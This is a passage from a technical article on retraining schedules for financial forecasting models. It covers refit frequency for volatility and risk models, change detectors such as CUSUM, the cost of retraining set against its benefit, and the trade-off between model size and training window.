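With $\phi = 0.8$, the expected squared error is $\sigma^2$ one day ahead and 2.48$\sigma^2$ five days ahead. Even with exactly correct parameters, a forecaster who updates the inputs every two days has an average squared error 32% higher than one who updates them daily, and updating every five days makes it 90% higher. This would produce the pattern that Audrino and Chassot found, including the sharp deterioration after only two days.

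The 2026 version of Audrino and Chassot's study, published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, still concludes that the choice of refitting frequency is critical. Their result is much better evidence for giving a volatility model the latest data every day than for retraining it daily. It will remain weak evidence for daily retraining until a test varies the age of the parameters while updating the inputs daily.

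### Refitting every model on the same schedule

Refitting all the models equally often can show whether HAR won only because its parameters were fresher. In *Estimation History and Retransformation in Machine-Learning Range-Variance Forecasting*, Appiah, Trindade and Rachev (2026) did this for 16 exchange-traded funds and five US stocks. From January 2020 to October 2026, they refitted every model at the start of each month and used the latest inputs each day to forecast average volatility over the next five trading days.

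They compared a linear regression with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, and gave both the same 18 inputs. The table shows QLIKE. Lower values are better, and their version can be negative. The rolling window covers 1,008 trading days, or four years, and the expanding window begins in 2004.

| Forecast | Rolling window | Expanding window |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, 18 inputs | −3.197 | −3.207 |
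| HAR | −3.178 | −3.191 |
| XGBoost, 18 inputs | −3.109 | −3.194 |
| Fixed rule, never fitted | −3.154 | −3.154 |

The linear regression did better than XGBoost on QLIKE with both windows, so a linear model can win without an advantage in freshness. The margin is small with the expanding window, and none of the differences in QLIKE is statistically significant under the most cautious test Appiah and colleagues used. XGBoost had about half the regression's squared error on the expanding window, but 95% of that difference came from one oil fund, and two thirds came from a single forecast on 21 April 2020, the day after the price of US oil futures fell below zero.

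The fixed rule in the last row gives a weight of 94% to the previous day's volatility estimate and 6% to the latest day's volatility. It is never retrained, yet it beat the version of XGBoost refitted every month on four years of data. Monthly retraining therefore did not guarantee that XGBoost would beat a rule with no fitted parameters, and whether it did depended on the choice of training window.

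XGBoost's weakness on the rolling window came mostly from 2020. Training on the longer history narrowed the gap between XGBoost and the linear regression, and 2020 accounts for 76% of that narrowing. In early 2020, the rolling window reached back only to 2016, so it contained no crash comparable to 2008. The researchers refitted the model at the start of March and not again until April, after the S&P 500 had reached its low.

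Refitting daily would probably not have solved this problem. The XGBoost settings required each leaf of a decision tree to contain at least 20 training observations, and each observation became available only after its five-day outcome was complete. XGBoost therefore could not form a leaf containing only crash days until about 25 trading days into the crash, which is about as long as the S&P 500 fell. The linear regression did not have this limitation because it can extrapolate.

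### Daily refits through the pandemic

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Score-Driven Volatility and Risk Forecasting*, refitted six models every trading day, the most frequent schedule that daily data allow. Each refit used a rolling window of about 4,000 days. From January 2020 to May 2026, they forecast the distribution of the next day's return on eight stock indices, including the S&P 500, the FTSE and the Nikkei 225.

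All six models update their volatility estimate with the same equation:

$$f_{t+1} = \omega + \alpha s_t + \beta f_t$$

Here $f_t$ is the logarithm of the variance on day $t$, and $s_t$ measures how surprising that day's return was. Two of the models calculate $s_t$ from a standard distribution. In the other four, a neural network with 97 parameters learns the distribution's shape. That shape determines how strongly the volatility estimate responds to large gains and losses. The variance changes every day through $s_t$ even if the forecaster never refits $\omega$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ or the network.

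In the first half of 2020, one version of the neural model forecast the full distribution of returns best in all eight markets. Another version had the lowest loss on a combined measure of tail risk in all eight. In most of these comparisons, a statistical test did not rule out several competing models, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

Zhao and colleagues refitted every model daily and did not keep a frozen copy, so their results don't measure the gain from refitting. The gain was probably small during the crisis. By the end of March 2020, about 60 of the 4,000 days in the window came from 2020, or 1.5%. By the end of June the share was about 3%, and a refit would have removed only about 6% of the squared bias caused by a shift at the start of the year. Crash days have more influence than ordinary days, so the actual figure could be higher. The rivals were refitted on the same schedule,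 so the neural models' advantage over them has to come from the shape of their distribution and how they estimate it.

Daily refits didn't stop the models' scores from getting worse either. For the S&P 500, the model with the best distribution forecasts in the crisis had a loss of 2.13 in the first half of 2020, compared with 1.42 over the whole test. Most of this increase was unavoidable because the loss includes the logarithm of volatility. If volatility doubles, even a perfect forecast's loss rises by 0.69.

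### A risk model that gained from quarterly refits

Retraining helped more in a model that did not use current market conditions as inputs. *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (Alswaidan, Jin and Varner, 2026) presents a model that simulates daily stock returns for stress tests. Like Hamilton's model, it assumes that the market moves between hidden states. Each state has its own distribution of returns. The researchers used past data to estimate these distributions and the probabilities of moving between states.

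Researchers used a model to simulate many series of returns for each of 30 large US companies. They scored it by the share of simulated series whose distribution a standard test could not distinguish from that of the actual returns. For the median company, this share was 97% on the data used for fitting but 69% on later data. Refitting the model every quarter raised the median to 85% and reduced the number of companies scoring below 60% from 11 to 8.

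Quarterly refits recovered 16 of the 28 points lost, or a little over half. The true fraction may be higher, because the loss is measured from the score on the fitting data, which overfitting inflates, and even a perfect refit might not reach that score. A monthly schedule, tested with 18 hidden states instead of three, recovered slightly more but took about three times as much computing.

Refitting helped the model this much because its simulations started from the long-run mix of calm and turbulent states rather than from that day's conditions. If a company's shares became permanently more volatile, the simulations could reflect this only after a refit. The model failed worst on companies whose returns entered a new regime after the fitting period, including the drugmaker Eli Lilly and the gold miner Newmont.

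Quarterly refits reduced the error in correlations between assets by much less. In a version of the model for six stocks and funds, the average error in the simulated correlations was 0.027 on the fitting data and 0.209 on later data. Quarterly refits lowered the later error to 0.185, removing only 13% of the increase. Correlations can change within weeks, and a model fitted to several years of data adjusts slowly.

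A recent fit also didn't protect the model from a sudden crisis. Alswaidan and colleagues ran a walk-forward test with six test periods on a fund that tracks the S&P 500. In the two periods containing the pandemic and the start of the 2022 interest rate rises, fewer than 10% of the simulated series passed. The other models in the comparison, including classical volatility models, failed in the same two periods. Turbulent days dominated those months, so the market's usual mix of calm and turbulent days described them poorly.

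### Which data a refit uses

Models failed to forecast US inflation in 2021 more because of the choice of training data than because of the form of the model. Stevanovic (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, attributes the failure mainly to data dominated by the Great Moderation, the period of stable growth and low inflation that began in the mid-1980s. These data contained few supply shocks like those of 2021.

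Frequent refits on such a history would have changed the forecasts slowly. With 36 years of monthly data before the break, 12 more months would have removed only about 5% of the squared bias from a shift in the average. Stevanovic instead tested three adjustments that give more weight to relevant experience: correcting the model's constant term, re-estimating the model on data from the 1970s, and weighting periods differently. These closed much of the gap in accuracy and also improved forecasts of eight other US price indices.

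The 1970s were easier to recognise as the right comparison after inflation had risen than they would have been at the start of 2021. But re-estimating on the 1970s data used no new observations, so the improvement can't have come from retraining more often.

### Evidence from retail sales

Researchers have compared retraining schedules more systematically for retail sales than for financial data. The retail studies aren't evidence about financial models, because traders can remove a pattern in stock returns by profiting from it, but they don't do this to weekly shopping patterns. A model that is never retrained should therefore lose accuracy more slowly on retail sales than on stock returns.

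The researchers define a retraining schedule by how many new observations they collect before retraining. *The cost of ensembling* (2025) uses weekly retraining as the practical benchmark for daily sales, since few businesses update such models every day, and compares it with longer intervals and with no retraining. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) tests intervals from 7 to 364 days on M5, a large public data set of daily Walmart sales.

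On one of Zanotti's measures, where lower is better, XGBoost scored 0.245 when retrained weekly and 0.253 with a 364-day retraining interval. LightGBM, another program for boosted trees, scored 0.246 and 0.251. Both were only 2% to 3% worse with the longer interval. Exponential smoothing, a classical method that forecasts from a weighted average of past sales, was 16% worse, rising from 0.249 to 0.288.

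A likely reason is that the tree models received recent sales as inputs, while exponential smoothing stores its estimate of the current sales level inside the fitted model. If so, that estimate goes out of date unless the forecaster updates it.

### Which targets reward frequent refits

Frequent retraining helps most when new information can reach the forecast only through the fitted parameters. This is true of a forecast of an average, a risk model that simulates from a long-run distribution, or an inflation model whose constant term represents normal inflation. If the level of the target shifts by a large amount relative to the noise, monthly or quarterly refits can improve such a model's forecasts a lot, provided the training window is short enough for the new data to matter.

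Volatility models usually have much less need for frequent refits, because their inputs already include the latest level of volatility. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a HAR model fitted on a window of several years forecasts almost as well with monthly refits as with weekly ones. HAR takes so little computing that a forecaster can refit it daily anyway, but this is unlikely to repair its forecasts in a crisis. There is a stronger case for refitting tree models often when volatility exceeds anything in their training data, although they still need several weeks of examples of the higher volatility.

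Frequent refits gain little when forecasting monthly returns because the signal is so weak. In the earlier example of a break in a return model, the avoidable loss was 0.09 out of an average squared error of 4.09. Refitting monthly instead of quarterly on a 60-month window would recover about 3% of that 0.09 in the first year, or less than 0.1% of the total error, which is too small to detect in any realistic test. For the same reason, yearly refits are a reasonable choice for large stock selection models, especially if each refit takes a lot of computation.

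Very short horizons are different because new data arrive quickly. If a model of price changes over the next few seconds uses a rolling window of ten trading days, one day of new data after a break replaces 10% of the window and removes 19% of the squared bias. Five days remove 75%, so frequent retraining could repair such a model within a week. But Sirignano and Cont's order-book network remained accurate for a year without retraining, so the relation it learned may break too rarely to justify retraining every day.

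## Retraining when a change is detected

A forecaster can monitor the model and retrain it when a statistic crosses a threshold, rather than on fixed dates. The statistic can summarise the model's forecast errors or the distribution of its inputs. This should avoid needless retraining in calm periods and lead to earlier retraining after a break. However, distinguishing a break from noise takes time, and a small break can do most of its damage before the forecaster detects it.

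### A cumulative sum of forecast errors

One of the oldest detectors is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The forecaster divides each forecast error by the usual standard deviation of the errors, which gives a standardised error $z_t$, and then updates a running total that starts at zero:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

The alarm sounds when $C_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. While the forecasts are unbiased, the errors average zero and subtracting $k$ pulls the total back down. If the average error rises above $k$, the total climbs. A second total, which uses $-z_t$, detects shifts in the other direction. According to the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026), the best $k$ is half the shift the forecaster wants to detect, because it gives the shortest delay for a given rate of false alarms.

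To detect a shift of one standard deviation, the forecaster would set $k = 0.5$ and might choose $h = 4.4$. In this example, a break occurs after day 2 and the alarm sounds on day 8.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_t$ | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| $C_t$ | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 5.0 |

The average number of observations before an alarm should be large when nothing has changed and small after a break. For normally distributed errors, a standard approximation is

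$$\frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166$$

where $\Delta$ is the average standardised error minus $k$. With these settings, it gives one false alarm per 500 observations and an average delay of nine observations after a shift of one standard deviation. Monitoring both directions doubles the rate of false alarms. Their timing also varies widely. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* notes that, for a simpler detector, the wait for a false alarm has a standard deviation about as large as its mean.

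False alarms become much more frequent when volatility rises. If the standard deviation of the errors doubles while the forecasts stay unbiased, the same detector raises an alarm about every 20 observations instead of every 500. A forecaster who retrained at each alarm would be reacting to noise. Dividing each error by a current estimate of volatility makes false alarms less frequent.

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure uses the same errors but adds up the evidence for every possible break date, whereas CUSUM relies on the most likely one. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) applies both to one stock's returns and suggests that Shiryaev–Roberts may be the better choice when breaks are rare. The method in *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change* (2020) adds up the errors from newest to oldest, so that those from before a break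 do not dilute the evidence. It detected breaks much sooner than an established monitoring test.

### Why alarms come late after small breaks

After $n$ post-break observations, the average standardised error has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$. It therefore takes $4/\delta^2$ observations for a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations to be two standard errors from zero, which is clear evidence of a break. But training on the new data alone beats training on an unlimited history after a quarter as many observations, $1/\delta^2$, or 25 for a shift of 0.2. The last column of the table shows the average CUSUM delay with one false alarm per 500 observations.

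| Shift, in standard deviations | Discarding old data pays after | Two standard errors from zero after | Average CUSUM delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 100 | 84 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 16 | 26 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

CUSUM detects larger breaks much sooner, but it still needs several observations because it tests repeatedly and the break date is unknown. Its delay of 84 observations for the smallest shift also depends on tolerating fairly frequent false alarms. Allowing only one false alarm per 2,500 observations would raise that delay to about 150. For a shift of 0.05 standard deviations in monthly stock index returns, the average error would take 1,600 months, or 133 years, to reach two standard errors from zero.

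This detector can miss a changed coefficient entirely, because if the input averages zero, the errors still average zero after the change. The forecaster can monitor the product of the error and the input instead, but the same delay applies. In the earlier example of a return model whose coefficient went from 0.2 to −0.1, retraining on post-break data beats the frozen model after about 45 observations, but clear evidence of the change takes about 180.

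The alarm is also of limited use unless the forecaster changes the training data. Suppose the model uses a rolling window of 60 observations. After a shift of 0.2, the window has usually dropped all the data from before the shift by the time the alarm sounds, so regular refits would already have adapted. After a shift of 1, the alarm sounds when only nine of the 60 observations come from after the shift, so a refit removes just 28% of the squared bias.

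### Monitoring compared with methods that need no detection

A forecaster can skip detection and always limit the influence of old data by using rolling windows, averaging over windows, or giving older data less weight. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2010), in *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change*, compared these methods with monitoring. Their monitoring strategy tests for a break every period, with critical values that allow for repeated testing, and uses all the data until it finds a break. It then treats the detection date as the break date, waits five periods, and moves gradually to a model fitted only on later data.

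Their theory ranks these methods for forecasting an average. In one case, the average shifts by a random amount with probability $p$ in each period, and the shifts accumulate. If the shifts have variance $\sigma_u^2$ and the history has $T$ observations, the largest part of the expected squared error is as follows.

| Method | Expected squared error, main term |
|---|---|
| All data | $\frac{1}{3}\,T p\,\sigma_u^2$ |
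| Window averaging | $\frac{7}{54}\,T p\,\sigma_u^2$ |
| Rolling window of $m$ observations | $\frac{1}{3}\,m p\,\sigma_u^2$ |
| Down-weighting | Stays bounded as $T$ grows |

Over a long history, down-weighting is best, followed by a short rolling window, window averaging and the full history. By these formulas, the rolling window beats window averaging only if it is shorter than 7/18 (about 39%) of the history.

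Random breaks can also reverse the ranking. If each break draws a new level around the same long-run average, old data remain informative, so down-weighting them becomes the worst method, while the other three tie in long samples. Eklund and colleagues found no general ranking for breaks of fixed size and date, because the result depends on their size and timing.

They also tested monitoring in the simulations described earlier, in which a model's constant term shifts once. The table shows typical errors relative to those of a model fitted on all the data.

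| Shift in the constant | Monitoring | Window averaging | 20-period rolling window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 2.8 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

Monitoring did no harm when nothing changed, but it improved forecasts little unless the shift was very large. Tests on economic data gave a similar result. Across 94 quarterly UK series in 2000–2008, window averaging reduced errors by 9.7% on average and monitoring by 2.8%, but on the worst series averaging raised the error by 30% and monitoring by only 4%. The gains were smaller on 97 US series, where a test on the full sample found breaks in only six. On the US series in 1975–1986, both methods did slightly worse than using all the data.

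### Weighing the loss from waiting against the cost of retraining

A detector indicates whether something has changed, but the forecaster also needs to know whether a refit is worth its cost. Katz (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, expresses this as a rule. The forecaster should act when

$$q\,K\,c_B > c_R$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the model is seriously out of date, $K$ is the number of periods the loss would last, $c_B$ is the loss per period that the update would avoid, and $c_R$ is the cost of the update. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being out of date, and if it is, it would lose $5,000 a month until the next scheduled refit in 12 months. The expected loss from waiting is 0.4 × 12 × $5,000, or $24,000. If a refit today could avoid only 28% of that loss because there is little new data, it is worth at most about $6,700.

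Computing is often the smallest part of the cost of retraining. Katz also counts engineers' and analysts' time, validation, governance and the disruption from unstable forecasts. At the Dutch bank ING, which forecasts how much capacity its servers need, a data scientist has to check each retrained model before it is used. Because a change could be detected outside working hours, Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025), in *Prepared for the Unknown*, ruled out retraining immediately after detection.

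For an investor, changed forecasts also lead to trading costs. If a refit leads a $100 million fund to replace 30% of its holdings, the fund sells $30 million of assets and buys $30 million of others. If trading costs 0.1% of the value traded, the fund pays $60,000. Doing this every month would cost 0.72% of the fund a year, which could exceed the gain from slightly better return forecasts. Only the trading that the refit adds should count, since new inputs to the old model would have changed some positions anyway.

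Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, decide at each date whether to keep a classifier or train a new one. They minimise the sum of the classifier's error rates plus a penalty $\alpha$ for each retraining, where $\alpha$ is the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. If retraining costs $500 and the model makes 10,000 predictions a month at $1 per mistake, $\alpha$ is 0.05. Retraining then saves money if it lowers the error rate by one percentage point for more than five months.

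Their method estimates that gain by forecasting the accuracy of both the current model and models not yet trained. It learns from a record of at most 10 to 20 earlier models and allows for the uncertainty of its forecasts. It had lower total costs than rival methods on seven classification data sets, two of them synthetic, but none of the tasks was to forecast market returns. Regol and colleagues also found that drift detectors retrain far too often when retraining is expensive, because their thresholds don't depend on the cost.

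*Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (Katz, 2026) proposes a rule for when to replace a model's parameters. A second copy of the model updates continuously in the background, and the forecaster replaces the model in use when the two differ enough. The copy uses computing time every period, so the saving comes from validating and replacing the model less often.

Katz tested this rule on synthetic data from a regression with one input. Across 72 settings with a shift, the rule always had a lower total cost than the best calendar schedule, by 32% on average. It beat a tuned CUSUM in 58 settings, but by only 2.5% on average, and it lost to CUSUM in most settings where the retraining cost was very low. A version that estimated the expected loss and compared it directly with the retraining cost beat CUSUM in only 6 of the 72 settings. The cost rule may be right in theory, but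 errors in estimating the loss can make a simple threshold work better.

In a paper on re-specification, Katz refits a model's parameters every month and studies when to search again for its best form, such as whether it should include a trend. On 47,982 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, searching every eight months instead of every month raised the error by 0.06% and cut the computing time to 17%. A classical detector based on the model's errors did no better than a schedule with the same number of searches. A detector that compared the model with alternatives on recent data needed more computation and improved on an eight-month schedule by well under 1%.

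### Triggers tested against schedules

In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) found that periodic retraining beat error-based triggers after both abrupt and gradual changes. On synthetic data, periodic retraining's accuracy after the change was 8.6 to 16.0 percentage points higher. Each method could retrain only a limited number of times, and one trigger used most of its retrainings on noise before the change. Another, ADWIN, which compares average errors in older and newer data, missed gradual changes. The triggers did better only when the old and new relationships kept alternating. Dasari's real data sets cover network intrusions and loan defaults.

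Only two of the machine learning tests in this section used market prices. In *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting*, Kwak, Jung and Park (2026) trained a small network to predict when a forecasting model's errors were about to rise, and retrained the model when the network predicted a large increase. Their trigger had the best average rank across eight data sets for each of three forecasting models, ahead of periodic retraining and an adapted version of Regol and colleagues' method.

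Results were mixed on the one financial data set, daily exchange rates. The trigger reduced a linear model's squared error from 0.0888 without retraining to 0.0776. It raised a Transformer's error from 0.0939 to 0.1125, the worst result of any method, so even well-timed retraining can evidently make a model worse.

Kwak and colleagues also report that their trigger beat the same number of evenly spaced retrainings on seven of the eight data sets. The evenly spaced version did suspiciously badly, though, which weakens the evidence that the trigger timed retraining well. On one set of hourly electricity transformer data, the evenly spaced version had an error of 0.562 with about 17 retrainings, while ordinary periodic retraining had an error of 0.451 with 16. The trigger's error was 0.450, barely better than ordinary periodic retraining.

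In *Entropy-Triggered Retraining as Nonequilibrium Entropy Production in Deployed Machine Learning Systems*, Shikhman (2026) used changes in a model's inputs, rather than its errors, to trigger retraining. The model predicted whether a fund tracking the S&P 500 would rise the next day. The trigger retrained it 2% as often as a daily schedule. Its log loss, a penalty for poor probability forecasts, was 0.7016, against 0.6984 for daily retraining. But always forecasting 50% gives a lower loss of 0.693, so the trigger mainly avoided retraining a model with no useful signal.

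Monitoring inputs gives an earlier warning when outcomes arrive late, as they do for 12-month returns. It can detect a covariate shift, but it misses a concept shift if the input distribution stays the same. In Shikhman's test on heartbeat recordings, retraining triggered by input monitoring had a log loss of 0.322, compared with 0.129 for retraining at every step.

### When to use a trigger, a schedule or both

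A trigger is most useful when breaks are large relative to the noise, arrive at irregular times and last long enough to make a refit worthwhile. In Katz's simulations of changing model forms, an eight-month schedule beat a trigger when changes came exactly every 24 months, but the trigger did better when their timing was irregular. After a permanent shift in level, searching every month beat every trigger. When the data contained outliers or a brief disturbance, the methods that seldom acted did best.

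Retraining after detected changes had a similar weakness with short changes in ING's server data. It required 50% to 67% fewer refits than monthly retraining, and accuracy was about the same for most of the 16 series. But on one machine's memory use, where changes were sudden and brief, the error was 19% higher. After each alarm, the detector had to collect new data before it could detect another change. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues propose retraining on a schedule for series like this one, and retraining the others when a detector signals a change.

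Retraining on a schedule is the better default for a model of monthly returns, because most breaks are too small to detect in time. Retraining when a detector raises an alarm is more useful for a volatility model that lacks current volatility as an input, since shifts in its target can be large and daily outcomes arrive quickly. A forecaster can also combine the two by setting a maximum age for the model and retraining sooner if a detector with a high threshold raises an alarm. After an alarm, the refit should give recent data more weight or average over several windows.

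Sometimes the best response to an alarm is to delay retraining. In the earlier return example, a model fitted only on post-break data needs more than 400 observations to beat a forecast of zero. Until then, an investor would do better to shrink the model's forecasts towards zero and take smaller positions.

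## Choosing the model's size: whether smaller models adapt faster

Many practitioners believe that small models recover from a structural break sooner than large ones. Alexander Denev, co-founder of the inflation forecasting firm Turnleaf Analytics, made this claim in *Why know-it-all LLMs make second-rate forecasters*, a 2025 article on the finance news site Risk.net. He said that a simple model with fewer parameters is "quicker to change by construction".

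Denev gives the example of a model that forecasts inflation from gold stocks and a few other data sets. Gold stocks jumped in January as investors sought protection against inflation, and he argues that such a model picks up this kind of change quickly. But the forecast changes because gold stocks rose, even if every coefficient stays the same, so the example shows the value of a timely input rather than of having few parameters.

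A smaller model may adapt faster because it needs fewer post-break observations for an accurate refit, takes less computing to refit, or is easier for people to check. Researchers disagree mostly about whether it needs fewer observations.

### Why a small model can use a shorter window

Suppose that after a break the noise has a variance of 1 and the predictable part of the outcome has a variance of 0.05. A large model with 20 inputs could capture all of the predictable part, while a small model with two inputs could capture 0.03 of that 0.05 variance. The forecaster fits both models only on the $n$ observations since the break.

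Estimation error is roughly the number of coefficients divided by $n$. The small model's error, not counting noise, is therefore $0.02 + 2/n$, and the large model's is $20/n$. A forecast of zero has an error of 0.05.

| Observations since the break | Small model | Large model | Forecast of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 900 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.050 |
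| 2,000 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.050 |

The small model beats a forecast of zero after 67 observations, or about three months of daily data. The large model needs 400, or about 19 months, and overtakes the small model after 900, or about three and a half years. If another break comes before then, the small model is better throughout. With a signal a tenth as strong, all these periods would be ten times as long.

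The large model could also train on data from before the break, but this would introduce the bias described earlier, so the choices of model size and training window depend on each other.

### An error bound with three parts

Capponi and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. For a model from a class $F$, such as linear regressions or random forests, fitted on $n$ observations, the error beyond unavoidable noise satisfies

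$$\text{error} \;\lesssim\; \underbrace{A(F)}_{\text{misspecification}} + \underbrace{r(F,n) + \frac{1}{n}}_{\text{statistical uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\max_{\tau}\, TV(P_\tau, P_t)}_{\text{non-stationarity}}$$

with high probability. The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most a constant times". The proof assumes that observations from different periods are independent.

Misspecification is the error that would remain if the forecaster could fit the model on unlimited data from today's market. It is large when the model is a straight line and the true relation is curved. Statistical uncertainty, $r$, is the bound's measure of estimation error. It rises with the flexibility of the model class and falls as the training window gets longer. For a linear model with $d$ inputs and a window of $n$ observations, $r$ is at most proportional to $d/n$.

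The non-stationarity term compares the distribution of inputs and outcomes today, $P_t$, with the distribution in each period $\tau$ of the training window. $TV$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability under the two distributions. If a daily fall of more than 3% had a 1% probability in an old period and has a 9% probability now, the distance is at least 0.08. The bound uses the largest distance in the window, so it is pessimistic for a long window with only one unusual month.

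In the bound, the non-stationarity term depends on the window and not on the model, so a given amount of old data adds the same error to a small model as to a large one. Old data hurts a large model more only because the model needs a longer window to reduce its estimation error. Capponi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no estimation method can avoid an error of this order.

They illustrate the trade-off with one input $x$ between 0 and 1, one observation per period and a true relation of

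$$c_t x + \gamma \sin(2\pi x)$$

The slope $c_t$ changes by $\eta$ each period, and $\gamma$ is the size of a wave that a straight line cannot follow. The flexible alternative is a kernel regression, which can fit any smooth curve. With a window of $k$ periods, the terms have these orders of magnitude:

| | Linear model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecification | $\gamma^2$ | 0 |
| Statistical uncertainty | $1/k$ | $1/k^{2/3}$ |
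| Non-stationarity | $k\eta$ | $k\eta$ |
| Best window | $\eta^{-1/2}$ | $\eta^{-3/5}$ |
| Error with the best window | $\gamma^2 + \eta^{1/2}$ | $\eta^{2/5}$ |

If all the constants are 1 and $\eta = 0.0001$, the linear model's best window is 100 periods, with an error of $\gamma^2 + 0.01$. The flexible model's best window is about 250 periods, with an error of about 0.025. The linear model is more accurate when $\gamma = 0.1$, where its error is 0.02, and less accurate when $\gamma = 0.2$, where its error is 0.05.

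These numbers are order-of-magnitude estimates based on an upper bound, so a forecaster can't use them to choose between windows of 100 and 150 days. They do show that the choice of model depends on the speed of the drift. If the drift were a hundred times slower, the flexible model would win even at $\gamma = 0.1$, with an error of about 0.004 against the other model's 0.011. The best windows would then be about 1,000 and 4,000 periods.

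The same terms also apply to a sudden break. Suppose the old and new distributions are 0.04 apart and the forecaster can train on either the full history or only the post-break data. With constants of 1, discarding the old data lowers the linear model's bound once $1/k$ is below 0.04, after more than 25 periods. For the flexible model, $1/k^{2/3}$ must be below 0.04, which takes more than 125 periods. The linear model adapts faster in this sense, but whether it forecasts better afterwards still depends on $\gamma$.

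### Evidence from US industry portfolios

Capponi and colleagues tested the trade-off on the returns of 17 US industry portfolios from January 1990 to November 2016. They used 129 inputs, including past industry returns and the returns of 94 portfolios sorted by company characteristics. Each month, they fitted three models for every industry:

- a ridge regression, which is a linear model with a penalty on squared coefficients, on the last 64 months
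- a random forest on the last 64 months
- a random forest on all the data since September 1987.

In several years, including 1994, 1996 and 2003, the forest with the shorter window had a higher R² than the forest with the full history in at least half of the industries. During all three recessions in the sample, the ridge regression beat the forest with the full history in more than half of the industries.

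The ridge regression and the full-history forest differ in both model and training window, so comparing them in 2001 and 2008 doesn't isolate the effect of size. The 1990 recession is a better test because the ridge regression and both forests had the same training data, as fewer than 64 months of data existed until early 1993. The ridge regression, the simpler model, still usually did better. But this was a single short recession, and the forests had less than three years of data to learn from.

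A forecaster can't know in advance which combination of model and window will do best. Capponi and colleagues propose a selection procedure called ATOMS (Adaptive Tournament Model Selection), which works as follows each month:

1. Set aside 20% of the trading days in every past month for validation, and use the rest for training.
2. Fit random forests and three kinds of regularised linear regression, with various settings, on training windows from one month to the full history.
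3. To compare two models, calculate the difference between their squared errors on the validation days. Choose how many recent months to average over by adding an estimated cost of old data to an estimated cost of having little data, and taking the smallest total.
4. Pick one model at random and compare it with all the others. Keep only those that beat it, and repeat until a model beats all the remaining ones.

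The choice of validation window in step 3 makes the procedure adaptive. Suppose that over the last 60 months a forest's squared error was 0.4 lower than a ridge regression's, with a margin of error of 0.1. Over the last three months, the forest's error was 0.5 higher, with a margin of 0.3. The two estimates differ by 0.9, which exceeds their combined margins by 0.5. The procedure counts this excess as error from old data in the 60-month window and adds it to the window's 0.1 margin, for a total of 0.6. If no shorter window's estimate differs from the three-month estimate by more than their combined margins, the three-month total is only 0.3, so the procedure uses three months and chooses the ridge regression. If the three-month margin were 0.9, the difference between the 60-month and three-month estimates could be noise, and the procedure would use 60 months and choose the forest.

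The table shows the average out-of-sample R² across industries, measured against a forecast of zero. The fixed-window methods choose from the same kinds of model but always use the same amount of validation data.

| Method | 1990–2016 | 1990 recession | 2001 recession | 2007–2009 recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMS | 4.9% | 2.7% | 12.5% | 4.1% |
| Last 32 months | 2.2% | 0.9% | 9.6% | −0.1% |
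| Last 128 months | 4.1% | −3.1% | 12.3% | 3.5% |
| All history | 4.3% | −3.1% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| Cross-validation, 36 months | 3.5% | −0.9% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Regime-switching model | −2.6% | −44.1% | 8.1% | −0.8% |

ATOMS did best overall and in every recession, but in 2001 and 2007–2009 its lead over the best fixed window was only 0.2 percentage points. Its large lead in 1990 comes from a five-month test. The 32-month window then left out only the earliest one to five months of data, which include the stock market crash of October 1987. A few old months therefore account for the difference between 0.9% and −3.1%.

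The best fixed validation window was 32 months in the 1990 recession, 128 months in the 2001 recession and the full history in the 2007–2009 recession. Capponi and colleagues suggest that a longer window gives a more stable comparison because crisis data are so noisy, and that an earlier crisis may resemble the current one more than the preceding months do. Always switching to recent data in a recession would have worked badly in 2007–2009.

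Even a linear model can have many coefficients. The regime-switching model has about 260 because it fits a separate regression for each of two market states. In 1990 it had less than three years of daily data for estimating them, and Capponi and colleagues think the short sample may explain its R² of −44.1%.

The overall R² of 4.9% is far higher than the R² for single stocks, probably in part because an industry portfolio averages out news about individual companies. Fifteen of the inputs are monthly series, including some portfolio returns, and the researchers assign each month's value to every trading day in that month. Unless the values come from an earlier month, they would contain information about later returns, which would also inflate the scores of all the methods.

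In a portfolio test, ATOMS raised the average monthly Sharpe ratio from 0.303 with the full history to 0.333. The researchers charged only about 0.00016% of the value traded, so these figures are close to what they would be before trading costs. At a charge of 0.04%, the turnover they report would cost almost 0.5% a month.

The sample ends more than three years before the pandemic, so the results don't show whether ATOMS would have performed well in March 2020. They also don't isolate the benefit of small models, because ATOMS chooses the model, its settings and its training window together.

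### The case for very large models

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou dispute the premise that large models always need long training windows, which, if true, would be a strong argument for small models after a break. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), they prove that, under their assumptions, simple models "severely understate" how predictable returns are. In a 2025 presentation, *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly advises using the largest number of parameters "you can compute".

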